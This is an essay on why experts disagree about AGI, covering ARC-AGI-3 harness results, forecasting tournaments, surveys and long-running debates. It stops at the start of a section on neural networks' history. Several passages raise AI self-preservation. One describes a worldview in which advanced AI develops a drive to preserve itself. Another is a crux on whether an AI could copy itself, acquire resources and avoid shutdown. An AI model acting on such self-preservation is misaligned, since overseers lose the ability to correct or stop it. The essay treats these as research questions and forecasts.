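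A language model can't play a game by itself. It needs a harness, the software that shows it each new frame, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. ARC Prize ran Astra with two. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

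| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites the bottom row. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On this reading, much of the 99.9% result is due to the software around the model.

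OpenAI had already argued the opposite. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from those two models to see where their play went wrong, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at why its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing those two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

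ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things, which seems right. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the adapter shows what a customer could get from Astra in practice. There is real disagreement over ARC Prize's further belief that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. A defender of the adapter could say that nobody tests a person's intelligence by wiping their memory after each move. A critic could answer that people bring their own memory to the test, while Astra needed OpenAI's software to supply one.

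TNW's headline exaggerates, though. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, so most of the gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% presumably comes from the model. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of games. The widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is misleading in the other direction, because it mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

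More evidence can settle this part of the dispute. ARC Prize will report results from both harnesses from now on, and a few more models should make clear how much each harness contributes.

### What success at the games shows

Experts find it harder to agree on what a high score means, whichever harness produced it. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, argued about this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. Chollet defines skill as being good at a task, and intelligence as the ability to master a new task quickly from very little data. He thought language models did well on most benchmarks by memorizing, and that "with enough scale, you can always cheat". Patel objected that Chollet was calling the same performance skill in a person and memorization in a machine. They argued for a while without making progress, because Patel was judging intelligence by its results and Chollet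 by how a system gets them.

Chollet said he would change his mind if a model adapted on the fly to something truly new. Astra has at least come close. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency. Someone who shared Chollet's view in 2024 should have moved some way towards Patel's by now.

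They didn't have to change their minds completely. Early in 2026 Chollet predicted that models would master ARC-AGI-3 within about a year, and that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it directly. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would deserve less credit for learning new ones, and outsiders can't tell from the score how much practice Astra had. Sarma and colleagues describe research that raised a similar concern about GPT-4. It correctly guessed missing answer options in a popular test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Reducing the uncertainty about Astra will take more than argument, and OpenAI could help by disclosing what it trained the model on.

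Experts with different views could also find support in the replays. Astra wrote itself notes in a private shorthand, such as "retract10 to2", that recorded where objects were and the order of moves to make. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. Marcus could take them as evidence that intelligence needs explicit symbols, and LeCun that it needs a world model. A supporter of scaling could reply that a language model developed both without anyone building them in, and on this evidence the supporter of scaling has the better case. But the games are small, closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, so LeCun could still doubt that written notes would be enough in a less predictable setting, such as a kitchen.

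### Different meanings of AGI

Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

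ARC Prize also celebrated the result but declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and one set of games can't establish that. OpenAI's founding charter instead defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work. The two organizations could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, for example if it handles office work well but learns some new skill slowly. "Human level" is also ambiguous. People can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public ones, because the score also penalizes wasted moves.

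In principle, people could remove this source of disagreement through argument, by agreeing on a definition and sticking to it, but in practice they do neither. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but objects that Marcus helped to write one definition of AGI and then shifted to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. If that is fair, Marcus is also making the question harder to settle.

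Experts who agree on a definition can still make very different forecasts. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil forecast when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Their median forecasts were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively.

### The capability crux and the case for a hidden algorithm

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute. The central one in AGI forecasting, which Sarma and colleagues call the capability crux, is whether scaling existing deep learning methods with more compute and data will be enough or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. They divide it into two questions: whether scaling will keep delivering gains, and whether those gains will lead to general intelligence. A smooth fall in prediction error is good evidence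 on the first question but weak evidence on the second.

The more pessimistic researchers add that today's models may also be unable to invent the approach that would replace them. If so, scaling could not lead to AGI by automating AI research, and people would have to find the new approach themselves.

Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If those models can handle unfamiliar problems, cause and effect, and long chains of steps, the case for scaling becomes much stronger, but if they stay brittle despite the extra compute, the case for a new approach becomes much stronger. This is a sensible test, but somebody has to decide which problems count as unfamiliar. According to the review, nobody has a reliable way to tell real generalization from very good interpolation (answers that stay close to the training examples), so the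 test leads back to the argument between Chollet and Patel.

People also start from different views of what intelligence is. Steven Byrnes starts from the brain, which he takes as proof that a simpler and far more powerful learning algorithm exists. Many of his critics start from the record of deep learning. One of them pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer (the design behind most language models), including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, match it but don't substantially beat it. The critic concluded that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale, which makes an undiscovered, far better algorithm less likely. Another reader replied that the designs are all neural networks that learn to predict text, so the bottleneck might come from that approach and not affect a brain-like system.

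Both readings are consistent with the designs performing alike. The comparison counts against anyone who expected a small change in architecture to produce a large improvement, but Byrnes expects a much larger change in architecture.

A second objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but argues that people could have invented wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin years before they did. Other readers doubted that the algorithm would be found in the next decade, given how long neuroscientists have been looking. The best reply came from a commenter who put the cost of a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime at $200,000, falling to about $30,000 within five years. Few people could afford to experiment at that scale until recently, so past failures to find the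 algorithm are weaker evidence than they seem.

The two sides also picture learning differently. Suppose an AI has to run a restaurant. Byrnes says that people who expect AGI from language models tend to imagine a research project, where someone collects emails and files from successful restaurateurs or builds a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. No human owner learned that way, and he thinks AGI wouldn't have to either. One critic saw no important difference, because the AI ends up able to do the job in both cases. Byrnes answered that the research project may be slow or expensive, or impossible if the data don't exist.

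This exchange clarified the disagreement, but further argument probably can't resolve it. Evidence could. Finding the algorithm would immediately show that Byrnes was right, whereas each year without it should lower his confidence only a little and can never quite refute him. The strongest evidence against him would be a language model doing what he says existing AIs can't, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help.

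### How far to extend a trend

In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for four hours about how to project recent progress forward. They were colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and had access to much the same data. Barnett expected AI to push American economic growth above 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected that to take 30 to 35 years or more.

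Barnett argued that in a decade AI had mastered games, then language, then much of mathematics. He thought perhaps only one or two big problems remained, chiefly agency, the ability to plan and act over many steps without supervision. Erdil replied that developers had increased computing power about a billionfold in that decade and might manage only another thousandfold in the next few years. He also thought that solving one problem had usually exposed another that nobody had foreseen.

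Erdil and Barnett agreed that the models of early 2025 failed at some very simple tasks. In one, a password was in one of 16 files, and the model was told that if any file was empty, all the lower-numbered files were empty too. The password had to be in file 16, because otherwise that file would be empty and so would all the rest. Models opened files at random instead. In another task, a model could earn $3 for finding a password in one of ten files but had to pay $1 for each file it opened. The models played, although the sensible choice was not to. Erdil took these failures as evidence of a deep gap in the models' abilities, since the same models could recall obscure theorems. Barnett thought they were flaws that engineers might fix within a few years.

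Barnett also asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way". Erdil had already cut one of his forecasts from about 40 years to 30 after underestimating progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue. The question was fair because a forecaster who expects to shorten their estimate again should shorten it now. Erdil replied that agency, which he cared about most, had shown no comparable trend.

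That defence is weaker in 2026. METR has measured a steep rise in the length of software tasks that models can complete, and Astra can explore and plan in games it hasn't seen. Neither result shows that a model could run an office for a year, so Erdil could keep a longer timeline than Barnett's, but probably not for the reasons he gave in 2025. More evidence should bring their forecasts closer. Economic growth would be the final test, and that test will take decades if Erdil is right.

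Abram Demski and Tsvi, two researchers who worry about the risks of AI, had a similar argument about the trend itself. Demski thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2029. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi tried to write out the reasoning behind such forecasts: AI keeps succeeding at new kinds of task, and although it does worse when a task is truly novel, current research will soon produce systems that succeed at novel tasks as well. Tsvi asked for a justification of the last step beyond saying that it is obvious.

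Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Tsvi answered that models learn from what people write, so we should expect them to stall in the human range. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

Demski's second argument was better. When plain text prediction ran into limits, developers added training on human ratings of answers, and later on problems that a computer can check. Each addition raised the limit imposed by the data. A listener objected that Demski could suggest a fix for any weakness Tsvi named, but there would always be weaknesses that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that researchers improving AI can fail as often as they like and try again, and that they don't need to fix every weakness, only enough for AI to take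 over the research.

Tsvi's remaining objection was about where ideas come from. He thinks that a child works out the concept of a chair largely alone and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model copies the concept. At the time, Demski agreed that models handled textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he tried them on new mathematics. OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. That is evidence against the expectation that models would keep failing at original proofs. It doesn't fully answer Tsvi's objection, because a proof might come from combining existing ideas in a very long chain. To settle the question, he and Demski would first have to argue their way to an agreement on what counts as an original idea, and then wait for evidence.

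### Judgment that experts can't put into words

Tsvi says he often asks people who expect AGI soon to spell out their reasoning, mostly without success. He suspects their reasoning is missing a step. But daily work with models may have taught some of them things they can't easily put into an argument.

People do change their minds through practice. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Experts can also learn from practice that they were too optimistic. Patel told Chollet that friends at leading AI companies had been sure language models would solve an early version of the ARC puzzles, but then got only 25% on the public set with one of the best models of 2024.

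Experience is not always reliable, however. In a randomized trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced software developers took 19% longer to do their work when they used early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If people can misjudge how a tool affects their own work, researchers' intuitions about where the whole field is heading also deserve some caution.

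Demski's experience shows how hard it is to pass this kind of judgment on. After talking to Tsvi, he thinks superintelligence is decades away, and after talking to Kokotajlo, he thinks it is years away. He can follow the arguments on both sides, but he can't tell from them how much weight to give each. More argument won't help much. An expert with a strong hunch could let a sceptic work alongside them or try the same tools, and both could write down what they expect before a test. If the hunch turns out right several times, it deserves attention even if the expert can't explain it.

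### Careers and money

Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers train on, so he gains if people believe that AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues describe a circularity in how outsiders read the market. Investors may take enormous spending on data centres as a sign that well-informed companies expect AGI, but the companies that spend the most also make many of the boldest forecasts, and they may be spending partly because they fear a rival will reach AGI first. Their spending is therefore not independent evidence for their forecasts.

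Interests can also affect the measurements. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but released a different version. These cases are a good reason to prefer outside testing. ARC Prize ran both of Astra's tests itself, so OpenAI's interest in a high score doesn't explain the 99.9% result, though it might explain which result OpenAI preferred to advertise.

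Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has a company to fund, and Marcus has a reputation to protect after decades of criticizing neural networks. But interests are a poor guide to what any one person believes. Erdil left Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, and one might expect him to promise investors quick results. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* reports that he and his co-founder expect it no earlier than 2045. (Patel, who hosts the podcast, discloses that he invested in the company.)

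Neither argument nor more evidence can remove an expert's financial interest, although strong enough results are harder to keep denying. It helps to have people without a stake run the tests, and to judge the expert's argument as if a stranger had made it.

### Whether the disagreements come in bundles

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines which beliefs go together. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated their familiarity with various technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. They read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

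Field found two worldviews. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would not have their own goals, that someone could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

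The worldviews are mostly about danger. Only one statement, that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, concerned the technical route, and only 27% agreed with it. Field does not include it in the five statements used to map the worldviews. Safety researchers were the most inclined to agree, with an average of 3.57, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. If financial interest drove opinion in a simple way, people in industry should have scored higher than academics. But these groups are tiny. Every average that Field gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

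Field attributes some of the scepticism about risk to unfamiliarity. People were less likely to call the risks overstated if they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion (the square of the correlation). The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, where they would have encountered both the worry and the terminology.

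The readings were a more direct test, because Field assigned them at random. If people doubted the risks mainly because they hadn't seen the arguments, reading some should have made them more concerned. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people continued past the reading. A short passage can't replace months of study, so unfamiliarity may still play some part, but this survey gives little reason to think it is the main cause of their doubts.

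## How far argument has moved opposing experts

Field's short readings barely changed anyone's mind, perhaps because his readers needed more time or someone to answer their objections. Two longer studies provided both. In one, paid participants argued for months, and in the other, matched opponents had repeated conversations. The two sides did not come close to agreement in either study. Both studies were about the danger of AI rather than the technical route to AGI, so only some of their findings apply here.

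### A tournament with prizes for good arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, to forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and disease. It gave them 59 questions to debate, and they typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

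Everyone began by forecasting alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, which they merged into mixed teams in the third stage. Finally, each team read the forecasts and reasoning of other teams. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and could revise them.

For questions with answers by 2024 or 2030, the organizers set aside prize money and used a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected result if they report what they really think. A simple example is to fine a forecaster who says $p$ an amount $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Someone who really believes the probability is $q$ then expects to pay

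$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$.

The answers to questions about the distant future will come too late to award prizes, so for those questions the organizers also paid people for accurately predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, defends this method in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). In an earlier experiment on 1,500 members of the public, people who tried to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for being right, and better than people with no incentive. But the experiment used short-run questions, so it doesn't show that the method works for questions about 2100. Teammates also voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

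Karger gave these figures for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (the last two rows are simple arithmetic):

| | First stage | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points but shrank much less as a ratio. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. Karger attributes little of it to argument. AI safety was getting more attention in the news, which might have reassured the experts anyway. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the first and last figures partly describe different people. The institute's first full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023),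 described the overall result as "minimal convergence of beliefs".

The format may have been part of the problem. People argued mostly in typed comments, and had already been arguing for months when the two groups met. Some participants later said that they had run out of energy or had wanted to get on a call. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Sometimes an expert would base a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. Those exchanges made no progress. But people sometimes revised their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. One would expect roughly this, because people need to trust someone's judgment to give weight to their opinion, but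 not to learn from a fact they point out.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may have kept their views because they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The lack of movement would be harder to explain if they were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

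The second of these findings is the stronger evidence, because people who have listened to each other for four months should know roughly what the others think. The first could reflect an expectation that AI's power will grow exponentially, which would lead someone to make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. Karger says that such a curve is very hard to tell from a flat line near its start. Neither group's record gave the other a reason to defer to it on every question. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 short-run forecasts that the institute later scored. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more.

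A separate survey casts some doubt on these numbers. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and they said 2%. After it showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, they said 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, it found that some people had just been picking the lowest number. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities, and by 2024 nobody had tried this on them. Still, if rewording a question can move people that far, it would be unwise to read much into a shift from 0.5% to 0.38%.

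### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had never properly heard each other's arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement.

The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The other 11, labelled "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

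The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Sceptics began by reading a series of essays arguing that advanced AI should be taken seriously. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarized each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the online forum when a discussion turned hostile.

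The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but at most two or three of the six seem to have moved because of anything they heard from a sceptic. GPT-4 had just come out, and three said they were reassured by how seriously governments and the public were taking AI risk. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave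 no reason.

The two sides do seem to have understood each other. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each side's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had said. For example, both sides' lists of sceptical arguments included the points that extinction would take many unlikely steps and that killing everyone is very hard. There was at least one omission: the sceptics' summary left out a concerned participant's argument that *survival* also depends on many things going right. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own account thought this argument was central to the whole dispute.

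Even so, these people knew far more about the arguments than most AI researchers do. Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, while both camps in the 2023 study cited it among the best arguments for concern. Ignorance may explain some of the disagreement in the wider field, but it can't be the main explanation here. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 did not, though nobody has tried 1,000 hours under these conditions.

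The study did much more to locate the disagreement than to reduce it. Both sides thought it likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

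The two groups' dates reflected different views of how the world works. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived, and were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Another of the institute's readers objected that this greater trust in theory may not be a matter of temperament, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory when past experience counts against the prediction. That seems a fair account of why the concerned argued as they did, but it doesn't make long chains of reasoning about the future any more reliable.

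### The search for a decisive test

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth. For each, they estimated how likely it was and how worried they would be if it happened.

The best question for narrowing the gap between opponents' forecasts was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average cut that gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

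This sounds like a very poor result, but much of it is arithmetic. A person's present forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the crux, then

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or above. The same equation limits how far a crux can narrow the gap between two people. If both give $C$ the same probability, and one will be more worried than the other whatever happens, the average gap over the two outcomes equals the gap they have today. A crux can narrow the gap on average only if they disagree about how likely the crux is.

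The METR question has this property. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Karger, sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of finding the dangerous abilities, but such a finding would have raised their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would have become less worried if nobody had found these abilities by 2030. Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, therefore presumably comes from the abilities not appearing.

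The 5% is thus an average for a single question. Evidence from the next few years could move people much more, either through one surprising answer or through several answers together, whose combined effect the study didn't measure. The Forecasting Research Institute also argues that if one question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

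The two sides wanted to know different things, so evidence that settled one side's doubts would often not have changed the other side's view. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic growth and general progress in AI capabilities, though often debated, mattered little to either side.

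The question of whether people in their own camp would change their minds by 2030 was highly informative for both sides. This might be simple conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a colleague's change of mind as a sign of important news. If they are right, a sceptic of language models is more likely to be persuaded by another sceptic who has switched sides than by a proponent such as Amodei.

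### What carries over to the routes

Disputes about routes ought to be easier to settle than disputes about catastrophe. Each route produces test results and products long before it produces AGI, so general progress, which was a weak crux for danger, should be a strong one here. The tournament's two groups also disagreed less about how fast AI would advance than about what it would do to people. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. They also argued about scaling, and the people who were less worried tended to expect its gains to slow down.

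In other ways, the studies probably make persuasion look easier than it would be for LeCun and Amodei. The participants had volunteered, the organizers of the 2023 study had picked them partly for being collaborative, and probably few had a company that depended on the answer. Since even they barely changed their minds, a public exchange between the heads of rival companies is unlikely to be more persuasive. But the 2023 study deliberately recruited from the two ends of the range of opinion, so it provides little evidence about how easily most AI researchers, whose opinions are less extreme than LeCun's or Amodei's, would change their minds.

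Opponents who disagree on a forecast may still agree about what to do. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results, reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Karger wonders whether he should have looked for agreement on policies from the start. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since looked for similar agreement in a joint statement with the sceptics who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

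### The record of private and public argument

Some of the most persistent arguments about AI have taken place outside any study, between people who knew each other well. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, whose work on priors came up earlier, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to be spread over many competing groups, as in earlier economic transformations.

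Both men knew Aumann's theorem, but it made no visible difference. They ended the debate far apart, and Hanson was still writing in 2014 that he didn't find Yudkowsky's scenario convincing. The theorem doesn't show which person is at fault, so each could think the other was.

Yudkowsky tried again in 2021, in long written conversations that MIRI published. He and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued about how hard it would be to keep a very capable AI under control. He and Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to start the Alignment Research Center, argued about whether AI would transform the economy gradually or with little warning. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on because their views implied similar predictions for the next few years, though they eventually recorded different forecasts for a mathematics olympiad. Karger noticed the same thing in the tournament,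 where people who disagreed about the risks made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts.

In 2014 Nate Soares half hoped that you could shut two people in a room until they agreed. By 2023, when he was running MIRI, he thought that even weeks together wouldn't be enough. He had spent years trying to reach agreement with people who thought MIRI's approach was wrong, including an estimated 100 hours with Christiano (possibly as few as 50 or as many as 200) and roughly 105 hours in total with four people who were then or had been at Open Philanthropy. He had tried ordinary argument, moderated discussion, slow exchanges of letters and live written debate, but none of these noticeably sped up the process.

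Soares concluded that experts with entrenched views should mostly pursue the research they believe in instead of trying to convert each other. He still wants them to write down what they think, because it sharpens their own ideas and can persuade people who haven't made up their minds. He thinks you can persuade plenty of people but can't choose which ones. He also sees value in occasionally arguing with an opponent to find the weak points in your own case.

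He makes an exception for research that harms everyone, and that exception matters a great deal in AI. Soares thinks the race to build AGI endangers the whole world, whereas people at the leading companies think they are building it responsibly. To apply his advice to scaling, the two sides would first have to agree on whether the exception covers it, which is a large part of their disagreement. The advice works better for two researchers choosing between, say, world models and neurosymbolic systems, if neither thinks the other's work is dangerous.

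### How good Soares's evidence is

Most of the hours Soares counted were spent on the hardest cases. He chose people who were experienced, prominent and far from his own position, and he says established researchers already agree about most things they can test easily. Their remaining disagreements have survived years of argument. His experience is therefore a poor guide to how a typical disagreement between two AI researchers would go, though it may be a good guide to LeCun and Amodei.

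He also accepts that entrenched people make small shifts, and that these may add up. If each round of talks closed a fifth of the remaining gap, ten rounds would close almost 90% of it. The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% in 2023 is about that size. But half of the people who moved credited the news, and later rounds would probably achieve less than the first because people would already have raised the facts their opponents had overlooked.

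The most serious weakness is that Soares has nothing to compare his experience with. Without those 100 hours, he and Christiano might have drifted further apart, in which case the talks did more than he thinks. The two forecasting studies also lacked a comparison group that made forecasts at the start and the end without debating in between, so no one can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news. Adding such a group would be fairly cheap. Field randomized his readings, but most of his readers had no settled dispute with the writers.

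His survey is therefore more relevant to Soares's claim about bystanders, but it hardly supports that claim. Soares's own evidence is that people regularly tell him he convinced them of something, but people he failed to convince have less reason to get in touch. Still, a bystander may follow an argument for years and has no public position to defend. A debate over routes to AGI could affect which route a student in the audience decides to work on, even if neither speaker changes their mind.

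## How disputes over AI methods end

Soares and Christiano talked for about 100 hours without agreeing, but AI researchers have ended disputes about methods before. The best documented dispute, over neural networks, began in the late 1950s and ended twice, against neural networks around 1970 and in their favour after 2012.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplied each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, added up the results, and answered yes if the total was above a threshold $\theta$. After a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the weights in the right direction. The first important proof supported Rosenblatt's approach. It showed that if any set of weights could do a task, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections. The press paid little attention to the condition that such weights had to exist. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the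 US Navy, which was paying for the work, expected a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked which tasks have such weights. They favoured symbolic AI, which gives a computer explicit symbols and rules. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969) they proved that for some simple tasks the weights don't exist. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and ask for a yes when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron would need

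$$\theta \ge 0, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The first three conditions make $w_1 + w_2$ greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the fourth, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all four. Rosenblatt's machines also had fixed detectors between the image and the weights, and Minsky and Papert worked out how much of the image these detectors would have to cover. A machine of this kind can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one detector is connected to every point.

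An extra layer of units solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output is yes when only the first of them fires. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train the units in the middle. The book's theorems covered only networks without this extra layer. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and said researchers should try to confirm or reject it.

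Many readers took the guess as part of the proof. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes an "official" interpretation that the whole approach had failed and researchers had to abandon it. Olazaran found considerable room for other readings among the people who worked in the area.

### How neural networks lost support

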